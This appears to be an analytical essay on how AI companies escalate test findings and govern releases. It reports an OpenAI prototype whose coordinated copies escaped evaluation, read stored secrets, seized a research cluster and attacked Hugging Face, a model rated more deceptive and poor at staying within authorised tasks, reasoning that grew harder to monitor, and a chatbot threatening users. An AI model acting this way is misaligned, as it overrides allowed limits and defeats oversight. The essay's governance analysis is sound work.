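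A tester who got a high score from Astra could compare it with a published definition. The framework already specified who would judge the result and when development had to stop, so nobody had to invent a procedure that week. The tester still had to be willing to report the score, and the leadership had to be willing to accept it.

An employee who saw a model on the internet in May had much less guidance. OpenAI had no scale for rating how serious such behaviour was and no clear rule about which teams had to respond. The company admitted in its technical report that the behaviour of AI agents does not always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incidents. A security engineer might look for an outside attacker and find none, while a researcher might see a model cheating on a task, which happens often in training and is usually harmless.

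The purpose of the tests also mattered. The evaluation measured whether a model could build a working attack on a given program. A model earned no points for escaping its test environment, even though an escape was stronger evidence of hacking skill than a solved task. With Astra, the test directly measured the dangerous ability.

Astra also got attention because it was an upcoming product, which the company could not launch without formal reports on its abilities and safeguards. The prototype had no launch date, so there was no launch meeting where a senior manager would ask about it. European law has a similar gap. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the duty to report serious incidents applies once a company has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI never did that with the prototype.

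Having a threshold did not guarantee that anyone would apply it to everything OpenAI built. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that in late July safety experts argued that the break-in itself showed critical hacking ability. They had a good case, because OpenAI wrote in its own report that autonomous agents can work together and "successfully attack hardened production environments", which comes very close to the second part of its definition.

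One could reasonably reply that the definition concerns a single model, whereas METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 copies helping one another over several days, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. Even so, a company that wanted to know what its models could do had good reason to rate the prototype. OpenAI has published no rating for it, and in September described Astra as the first model it had placed at the critical level.

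### How much the alarm explains

OpenAI was under close scrutiny when it found Astra's abilities. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were demanding details of the break-in. The board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the company's review. Attorneys general from 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve evidence, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during tests. Staff at the leading companies signed a public letter about "pacing" AI development. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by former OpenAI employees Korbak, Wang and Balesni, puts the number of signatories from OpenAI at 394.

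An executive who ignored a bad test result that August would have taken an enormous personal risk, so the threshold may have contributed less to the response than the sequence of events suggests.

The clearest case is the pause in training. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It gave both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding as reasons for urgency. The same day, it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). Two weeks later, it wrote that it had paused the training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to strengthen its systems.

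OpenAI has not published when the pause began, but its 18 August announcement describes the two weeks as already over. If so, the pause started no later than 4 August, at least two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. In that case, the threshold cannot have caused the pause, although it may have kept the largest run on hold for longer. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

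Other measures were more clearly specific to Astra. The orders of 7 August and the extra monitoring applied to it by name. From then on, staff had to monitor Astra whenever it used tools, but other models of similar strength only during training and evaluations. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered.

Some evidence also suggests that the framework could prompt action without a scandal. In June 2025, as its models approached the "high" level in biology, OpenAI set out extra safeguards and tests. In February 2026, it treated a model as "high" in cybersecurity for the first time. But it did not pause development in either case. According to Fortune, August 2026 was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development in response to safety concerns.

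Most likely, the threshold let OpenAI go from test scores to a decision about Astra within a day, and the alarm made the company willing to accept a decision that would hurt it. It is much less certain that OpenAI would have done the same in the spring. The best evidence of its priorities then is the executives' reply to the two employees, which put the release date first.

### Two more versions of Astra

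In September OpenAI stopped another release, this time because of the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) adds that, according to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

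Staff had seen failings like these in May, but no action followed. By September OpenAI had introduced stricter alignment requirements and the model was close to launch, so the people who received the results were already deciding whether to release it. The case suggests that a behavioural standard can stop a release much as a capability threshold can, if someone sets it before the results come in. It is weaker evidence about how OpenAI would treat a model with no upcoming launch. Jain publicly gave the reason for the decision, but the reports do not establish whether she made it.

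OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the same month, the company said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

### New rules for stopping a run

In August OpenAI promised to add a procedure for misbehaving models to its existing plan for safety incidents. The procedure will set severity grades for behaviour and specify which grades staff must escalate. It will cover getting round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between separate models or runs. Staff had seen such coordination in both May and June. The procedure will also list the teams that must take part in a response and specify who decides whether to pause a run, isolate a system, warn outsiders who may be affected, or let the work restart.

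In one part that was already in use, monitoring software pages safety, security and research staff at any hour when it detects a likely breach of an important security boundary. Staff may end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the software detecting something worrying. It is working on a system that would stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answered the alert.

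The events of 19 July suggest how much difference this rule could make. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, the models read 956 stored secrets and took control of a research cluster. Had OpenAI classed the alert among the most severe, staff would have had to pause the work by 12:33, about two hours before the models read the secrets.

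The rule would have made a bigger difference on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The on-call staff had investigated that alert and knew the activity was real, but decided it did not justify stopping the evaluation. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that a severe alert was false before carrying on, and a genuine alert with an innocent-looking explanation does not meet that test.

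OpenAI's fix for the sighting in May is vaguer. An internal team noticed the behaviour, apparently without any alarm that would have triggered a 30-minute deadline. OpenAI says its procedure will ensure that staff triage and escalate what employees notice as well as what software detects, but it has given no deadline for this and named no one to receive such reports. It has also not published the names or job titles of the people who may approve a restart.

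OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. But the company had already used what it learned from the incident to improve detection of this kind of behaviour, so the estimate probably makes the monitoring look better than it is. OpenAI's own employees had also warned the company much earlier than that.

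Another weakness of the monitoring is that it relies partly on a model writing its reasoning in a form the software can follow. Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention that one of them had been investigating why staff had become less able to monitor the reasoning of Astra-class models. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September about reports that changes at OpenAI had made GPT-6 Astra harder to audit and more prone to deception. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had described Astra as its most aligned model to date. A model can behave better than its predecessor and still be harder to monitor, and the 30-minute rule is of little use if the software never raises the alert.

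That leaves employees as the second line of detection, and some of them may have become more cautious after OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni at the start of October. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and described a pattern of misconduct. The company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident.

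Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR had been his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. The three also denied giving a news site information about concerns over monitoring Astra.

OpenAI may have had good grounds that it cannot make public, and all three former employees have an interest in having their own version believed. In their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and others, they warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and no longer knew which conduct could get them fired. An engineer who notices a model somewhere it should not be is now more likely to find a rule requiring her to report it. But if she also wants to ask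 an outside expert what it means, she has to guess how the company will treat that conversation.

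## Anthropic's Frontier Red Team: from policy arm to research institute

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests the company's newest Claude models for abilities that could do serious harm, and it publishes much of what it finds. The team belonged to Anthropic's policy division in 2025 and has been part of a research unit called the Anthropic Institute since March 2026. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer, rather than the team, have the power to approve or stop a release.

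### Warning in time to prepare

Logan Graham, who helped found the Frontier Red Team in 2022 and leads it, wants to protect society from Anthropic's products, whereas an ordinary security red team attacks its own company's defences to protect the company. *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) describes a group of about 15 researchers, including a bioengineering expert and three physicists. They measure what someone could do with a model if they wanted to cause harm, and try to anticipate what AI will be able to do next year that it can't do today.

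In intelligence work, "strategic warning" means notice of a threat that arrives early enough for leaders to prepare. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) uses the term for the company's partnerships with governments. Anthropic's argument for the work was partly commercial, and it wrote that the work "helps us move faster, not slower". If the team plans its tests in advance, and the company has already decided which results call for stronger security, a worrying score need not halt development.

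The hacking results in the same post are a good example of such a warning. In less than a year, Claude went from solving under a quarter of a set of high-school hacking puzzles to solving nearly all of them. On a harder benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the tasks within five attempts, compared with about 5 per cent for Anthropic's best model a year before. The researchers also wrote new puzzles to make sure that the results did not come from answers in the training data.

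They also put Claude into simulated networks of about 50 computers. It could not carry out an attack by itself, but with a toolkit built by security specialists, it reproduced one resembling a well-known theft of personal data from a credit agency. In March 2025, a little over a year before Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, the researchers predicted that later models might no longer need parts of the toolkit.

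### Ten days in February 2025

The team's best-documented warning came a month before that post, when Anthropic was days away from releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Harry Booth and Billy Perrigo reported it in "Present Company" (TIME, 2026), which the Ukrainian news site Hvylya summarises. Five members of the team were at a conference in California when they received results from a controlled trial indicating that the model could help terrorists make biological weapons. They studied the results for hours in their hotel room but still could not tell whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed the release by ten days.

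Bloomberg Businessweek had told the story from the chief executive's side in May 2025. Senior safety staff messaged Dario Amodei on Slack, and he joined the team by video while it tested the model with outside biosecurity experts who were at the same conference. The staff offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours to keep the launch on time. Amodei refused. "If you do that, you will not do a good job," he recalled telling them. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

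The warning reached Amodei, who could act on it, while there was still time, apparently without passing through a product manager or a release committee. He decided to take longer and called the delay "painful". At the time, he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion.

The staff proposed the rush to protect the launch date, though nobody seems to have ordered them to, and Amodei turned it down. If he had accepted, the company would have kept its schedule and could still have said, truthfully, that its experts had checked the model. The good outcome therefore depended on his judgement that week as well as on how easily the staff could reach him.

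The delay settled the fairly narrow question of whether Claude could reliably guide a novice through the key steps of acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic concluded that it could not. Its March post describes small trials, probably including the one that caused the alarm, in which people planned how to acquire such a weapon. Those with access to a recent Claude model seemed to do better than those with only the internet, but even the best plan written with the model's help contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

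That kept the model below the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections that includes better security against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous answers. But in March the team reported that Anthropic's models were getting closer to the threshold. By the time the company released Claude Opus 4 that May, the team's assessments had led it to adopt ASL-3 as a "precautionary and provisional" step.

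Before acting on Opus 4, Anthropic only had to show that it could no longer be confident the model was safe, not that the model was dangerous. OpenAI later used the same reasoning for Astra. The February alarm proved premature, but it came about three months before Anthropic needed the protections, and the company had begun strengthening them by then.

### A new unit under the same co-founder

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had led policy work at OpenAI, ran the policy division in 2025. He told Goldman that putting the red team there was a "very intentional decision", because the team's evidence was meant to guide public debate as well as the company. Anthropic's other safety and security teams reported to its technical leadership.

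Anthropic launched the Institute on 11 March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). It combined the red team with two groups that study AI's effects on society and the economy. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* puts the initial staff at around 30. Clark leads the Institute as head of public benefit. It was also starting work on forecasting AI progress.

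Anthropic moved its lobbying to a separate, growing public policy organisation under Sarah Heck, a former White House official. That organisation works on subjects where Anthropic says it has "defined priorities and perspectives", such as export controls and the rules for AI safety. The people who measure a model's abilities therefore no longer share a department with the people who argue for particular laws. Those who do the measuring still have the same boss and are still instructed to make their findings public.

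It is harder to establish whether the team still influences releases. Anthropic promised that the Institute's findings would inform how the whole company acts. But Anthropic's current *Frontier Red Team* page describes the team's audience as decision-makers in national security, policy and industry, and does not mention the company's own release decisions. Anthropic's safety policy assigns "internal subject matter experts" to draft risk assessments and does not mention the red team.

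Members of the team may well be among those experts, and it would be odd for Anthropic to judge a model's hacking skill without them. If so, they have influence only by custom, and a future executive who found the team inconvenient could ask other experts to write the assessment without breaking any published rule.

### Who may overrule whom

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, first published in 2023. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It is built around risk reports, which the company must publish every three to six months. Each covers what the models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, which protections are in place, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

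After the experts draft the assessment, colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The draft and their comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or release that depends on it may proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, learn of the decision afterwards.

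| Decision | Who makes it | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Is the risk assessment good enough, and may the company proceed? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust receive the report and the staff comments afterwards |
| The same decision, when it rests largely on the argument that rivals' models add similar risks | The chief executive and the officer | The board and the Trust must both approve the report |
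| Should outsiders review a risk report? | The company, or the Trust if it asks for a review | The Trust approves the choice of reviewers, who can criticise but not block |
| Should the policy change? | The chief executive and the officer propose changes | The board approves them after consulting the Trust |

Read literally, the first row gives the officer a veto, because a decision needs two approvals. This is more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has, which can only make recommendations. However, Anthropic has not specified what happens if the two approvers disagree, and the policy does not require the officer to be independent of the people who train or sell models. An officer whose job depends on the chief executive may rarely use the veto.

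The officer also interprets the policy, checks major contracts against it, makes sure the work has enough resources, and receives reports of violations. This makes one identifiable person responsible for the whole process, which OpenAI's 2025 framework does not do. But the officer's duties are mainly to carry out the policy, and they do not include looking for abilities the policy fails to mention.

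On paper, Anthropic's board has less power than OpenAI's, which can reverse a release decision under that company's published framework. Anthropic's board could presumably do the same through its ordinary authority over the chief executive, but in most cases the policy only entitles it to be informed. The board must approve when Anthropic argues that overall risk is high but that its own models add little to it. Requiring more people to sign off in that case makes sense, because a company under competitive pressure would find the argument especially tempting.

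Employees can report suspected violations anonymously or by name. They can choose among several recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, the recipients must include a board member. The company must investigate, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter, even on complaints it could not substantiate. Anthropic (2026) records in its revision log that it widened these channels early in the year and added a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

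These protections are strong for someone who sees a colleague break a rule, but they fit a capability surprise less well. The channel exists for reports of "noncompliance", and an Anthropic engineer who saw what OpenAI's staff saw in May 2026 might not have known whether the model's unexpected behaviour violated the policy. She could raise the issue more easily if she were among the 200 or more employees who must receive the complete risk report, because she could point out that it omitted something she had seen. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to receive the complete report. Anthropic then narrowed the group, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material.

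### What the February 2026 rewrite changed

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next danger level before adequate protections were ready. The commitment was never absolute, and the version in force from May 2025 allowed the company to use temporary measures if they promptly reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

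In Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. It moved the strictest requirements into the recommendations and wrote that it could not commit to following them alone. It reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by The Next Web.

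Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it clearly leads its rivals in building AI that can automate research, it must make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk before going ahead. If all its rivals at that level have strong protections, it must first match them. Neither promise applies in the situation that seems most likely, a close race with at least one careless competitor. The company then relies on its own judgement, but it needs the extra approvals from the board and the Trust if it cites its rivals to justify going ahead.

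In exchange, the new policy gives outsiders more information, adding the regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals. It also covers some models that only Anthropic's own staff use. If the company determines that such a model poses much greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research than the models it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. This matters because a model may have no launch date, as was the case with OpenAI's prototype. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, and a model still in testing may not count as deployed.

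A forecast can also trigger one threshold in the new policy. Anthropic counts AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or *expects* AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling the speed means making two years of progress in one. If effective scale (computing power multiplied by improvements in algorithms) normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

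On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, which based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had published an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 that concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Evidently someone at the company was willing to act on a forecast before tests of a finished model confirmed it.

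METR, an outside reviewer, suspected that the moment had come earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the filing, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If METR was right, Anthropic recognised the change almost four months late, despite having far more information than any outsider. METR could publish its disagreement because Anthropic had given it extensive access, but it could not change the decision.

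### Withholding Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally fell outside the policy's main procedures. The current version lists four kinds of dangerous capability: helping novices make known chemical or biological weapons, helping experts make new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. It does not list hacking, and the revision log shows no hacking threshold removed since April, so the policy almost certainly had none when Anthropic made the decision.

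The company therefore used its discretion. It had made this kind of discretion explicit on 2 April, five days before the announcement, when it revised the policy to say that it could pause development whenever it thought fit, even if no rule required it. Anthropic described the revision as a clarification for readers of version 3.0.

The discovery came from internal testing, most likely by the red team. SiliconANGLE had reported in March that the team used Claude to search Firefox's code for vulnerabilities, then tested whether it could work out how to exploit them without help. Mythos excelled at both tasks. The team had been following Claude's hacking skill closely since at least early 2025, so it probably had suitable tests ready when Mythos arrived.

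Anthropic does not appear to have said which tester first recognised how large the advance was, or how the news reached the people who decided. Oddly, the public does know which chat program carried the February 2025 warning to Amodei. The later decision had much greater consequences, but there is less public information to learn from.

A data leak revealed the model's existence in late March. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune on 27 March that Anthropic was already testing it with a small group of customers and, in a spokesperson's words, "being deliberate about how we release it" because of the strength of its capabilities. These dates suggest that the warning had reached someone with influence over the release at least eleven days before the announcement of 7 April. The leak may have hurried the announcement, but it cannot explain the caution that the company had already shown.

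The red team had moved out of the policy division only 27 days before the announcement. Most of the relevant work must have begun under the old arrangement, so Mythos is poor evidence for or against the new one.

Unlike OpenAI with Astra, Anthropic had no written threshold for hacking to apply, yet it still held its model back. A company can therefore act on a warning without a threshold if its leaders take the danger seriously, but the decision is harder to repeat or check. Nobody outside Anthropic could look up how safe a successor to Mythos had to be before the public could use it.

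The company did not always have the final say, either. The US government issued an export control directive suspending all access to the later models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which none of Anthropic's internal rules provided for. Anthropic then released Mythos 5.2 in November. On November 30, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). He announced the pause in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he also proposed principles for AI legislation.

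### Does a policy team's warning count for less?

Anthropic's critics object to that mixture of safety decisions and political proposals. Jen Weedon, who studies red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that a red team's position in a company shapes its incentives. She thought placing the team under policy probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington, but also showed how "security and safety talk doubles as strategy". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has gone further and accused Amodei of using fear to obtain rules that would hurt Anthropic's competitors. Amodei called this "an outrageous lie".

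Weedon's concern applies even if the testers are honest. A finding that Claude is dangerously capable, unlike a finding that it is unimpressive, can support a law Anthropic wants and advertise the product. Even if every published result is accurate, the team may investigate and publicise the subjects that interest legislators and put off work on less interesting dangers.

Clark argued in defence that the public needs better information about powerful AI and that publishing it would encourage others to study the risks. He expected this to lead eventually to a much larger market for AI, though he said safety was the main motive. Wendy Anderson, a former US defence official, told Goldman that companies open about safety gain credibility with regulators and help to shape the rules.

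The team's audience in government has already been useful for safety. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested whether Claude would reveal sensitive nuclear information, in a classified setting that Anthropic could not have created alone. Anthropic and the agency then developed a tool that flags potentially dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. American and British government testers also examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release, and Anthropic drew on their results when it chose the model's safety level. A team in a research department might have struggled to arrange this work.

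Access to officials does not make a finding credible to everyone else, however. Clark told Goldman that he trusted some of the team's hacking tests because nobody had published them, so a model could not have learned the answers. But outsiders can't check unpublished tests. Reviews by organisations that do not share Anthropic's interests answer the critics better than any reorganisation would. METR's disagreement about automated research is valuable partly because Anthropic had reason to prefer a different conclusion.

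In 2025, Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, proposed testing whether the company would put its business second when its policy team raised a legitimate concern about national security. The best evidence so far that it would is Mythos, its most capable model, which Anthropic held back from general sale, at least for a time. Anthropic gave up less than it seems, because the limited release also brought publicity and close ties to major software companies, but a firm interested only in revenue could more easily have put the model on general sale.

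The move to the Institute answers part of Weedon's objection by taking the testers out of the department that lobbies, but it does not make them independent of Clark or of the company's wider message. The offsetting benefit, an audience in government, has proved less secure than it seemed in 2025. Within days of the policy rewrite in February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first American company to receive that label. The Next Web traces the dispute to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute did not concern the red team's findings, but it put Anthropic at odds with a department that had good reason to want the team's warnings.

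## Review councils at Google DeepMind and Microsoft

At Anthropic, an engineer can look up which two officials must approve a release. At Google, standing councils of senior staff make the equivalent decision after reviewing the testers' findings. Google publishes detailed rules about which test results should cause alarm, but since September 2025 those rules have not named the council that is told about them. Microsoft once shared a similar council with OpenAI, but reportedly tested GPT-4 on the public in India without that council's approval.

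### How Google's alarm works

Google calls the capability thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, "critical capability levels". To set one, staff work out how a model could lead to severe harm, then identify the minimum abilities it would need. The levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. The 2026 version added "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control.

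Google tests at intervals, so a model could cross a critical level between two rounds of tests. Google therefore sets an alert threshold slightly below the critical level to give warning first. As an invented example, suppose the critical level corresponds to 80 per cent on a hacking test, scores rise by 3 points a month, and full assessments are four months apart. A model can gain 12 points between assessments, so Google must set the alert at 68 per cent or lower. If scores rise twice as fast, Google must either lower the alert to 56 per cent or test every two months, and the framework allows both. Real alert thresholds may also draw on expert opinion, so they are less precise than this.

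When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response plan, which usually means applying protections. If they conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include resetting the alert threshold. This makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also allows the people who receive an alert to decide that the threshold was set too low.

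The alarm works only for models that Google tests properly. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if the model has clearly improved and the improvement could undermine the earlier case for its safety. To decide, staff look at factors such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and they may run shortened versions of the danger tests. An alarming but narrow new skill might barely affect the general scores, so staff could miss it if they skip the shortened tests.

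A prototype that Google never meant to release, like the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face, would not automatically get a full assessment. Google has partly addressed this by requiring staff to periodically assess the risk from any model that reaches the tracked level for evading oversight, including the risk from sensitive uses inside the company.

### Who tests, and who hears the results

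Until September 2026, a responsibility team of about 90 people inside Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, assessed the risks of the company's Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*. Google also has a Content Adversarial Red Team, which looks for dangers that standard tests might miss. It carried out more than 350 exercises in 2025, on subjects such as child safety, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Google gave Britain's AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments of the model from outside firms, including Apollo Research.

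Finding out where the results go is much harder. The February 2025 edition of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* gave three examples of councils that would review and approve a response plan after an alert. It joined them with "and/or", so a tester could not tell which one would take charge. The September 2025 edition dropped the names, and the current one refers to "the appropriate governance function".

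| Body | Published role | Date of the document |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council | May approve response plans; periodically reviews how staff apply the framework | February 2025 |
| Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council | May approve response plans | February 2025 |
| Google Trust & Compliance Council | May approve response plans | February 2025 |
| Google DeepMind Launch Review forum | Approves model releases | February 2026 |
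| AGI Futures Council | Advises management and the board on the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence | February 2026 |
| "The appropriate governance function" | Decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before an outside release | April 2026 |

The Launch Review forum is the most likely candidate for the last row, since it approves model releases. Google has not confirmed this in the framework, and its description of the forum does not name the members or the chair. The AGI Futures Council looks furthest ahead and has the most senior members, including some from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet, but it only makes recommendations.

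The 2026 framework has a one-paragraph section on governance. In it, Google says it has clearly defined responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", but does not identify who holds them. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the update an improvement overall but called this section thin and criticised Google's continued reliance on internal judgement.

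More now depends on that judgement, because Google has also made some of its critical levels less exact. Under the February 2025 definition, a model reached the level for assisting serious cyberattacks if it cut their cost by a factor of ten or more compared with the AI tools of 2024. Since September 2025, the test has been whether the model helps enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A tester can roughly estimate whether an attack has become ten times cheaper, but deciding whether the extra harm would be severe requires a view about attackers, defenders and how much damage society should tolerate.

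A good argument for the change is that a tenfold saving on an already cheap attack may do little harm. But the new threshold is vaguer and depends on opinion, so it matters more whose opinion counts. Google removed the councils' names in the same edition that introduced this threshold.

The current version also omits the February 2025 statement that a response plan might put deployment or further development on hold until Google had adequate protections. It still forbids an outside release until the governance function has accepted the remaining risk. In deciding this, Google may consider that other companies' public models are equally capable and have weaker protections.

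### An alert, and a restricted release

ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that the model was better at hacking than its predecessor and reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but not the critical level. Google disclosed this in the model's public documentation and kept its existing protections active. The alert therefore served its first purpose, identifying the danger while the model was still below the level Google considered severe.

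Outsiders can confirm little beyond the fact that the warning was triggered. The rules required a response plan, but the public account does not show who approved it or whether Google did anything it would not have done anyway.

Google took a more visible step on 30 September 2026, when it gave only a limited group access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in the same way in April, and OpenAI had done so with Astra earlier in September, so Google may have been following its rivals' example as much as its own framework. Alert thresholds are meant to warn about later models, and if Google treated the Gemini 3.1 Pro alert that way, it had months to prepare. No public evidence connects that alert to the restriction on Argon.

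Two weeks later, Dragan and Popa (2026) described Google's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Anca Dragan had helped lead the February 2025 framework. The accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), more than 90 pages long, compares the model with the critical levels, covers tests by outsiders, and considers whether Argon might notice a test and deliberately do badly. Google found that some parts of AI research were becoming automated but that the whole process had not sped up significantly.

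Google had been far less forthcoming a year and a half earlier. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that lawmakers accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust" for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a timely safety report. They also complained that the eventual report was minimal and lacked substantive detail about outside testing. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that the AI Security Institute had been among the model's testers. By November 2025 it had published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) on that model's risks. Outsiders can now learn a lot about what Google's testers measured, but less than they could in early 2025 about who receives the results.

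### The testers leave DeepMind

In August 2026 Google decided to move the responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, which handles public policy and relations with governments. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that some people inside the company feared the move would make the team less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. By contrast, Anthropic had separated its red team from its lobbyists six months earlier.

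One advantage of the move is that the testers no longer answer to managers whose main task is to produce a better Gemini. That task had become more urgent. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) describes how Google was concentrating its AI leadership in California to compete with the two companies. Koray Kavukcuoglu was in charge and under pressure to deliver results quickly, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had moved to a strategic role as chairman.

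A review council relies on testers to bring it findings, and testers rely on researchers to tell them when something odd happens. If the Launch Review forum is still at DeepMind, a warning from a DeepMind researcher now has to go through a tester in global affairs before it reaches the forum back at DeepMind.

### The board that Microsoft went round

Microsoft and OpenAI set up their joint Deployment Safety Board before any law or public pledge required one. In its response to the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, Microsoft (2023) said the board's procedures dated from 2021. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in further products. The review included discovering what the model could do, and Microsoft gave GPT-4 as an example of a model the companies had reviewed this way.

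In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Their investigation drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to a summary in Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the joint board. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* adds that Altman did not share the information with OpenAI's directors, and that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

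Microsoft's account and The New Yorker's can both be true, since the board may well have reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test but before Microsoft offered it more widely. In that case, the review came too late for the model's first users, although Microsoft had described the board as a pre-release check.

Microsoft released its new Bing chatbot to a wider public in February 2023. Within days, it had told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it had threatened other users. Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges because the chatbot tended to go wrong in long ones. This quickly addressed the symptom, but only after the public had discovered the problem.

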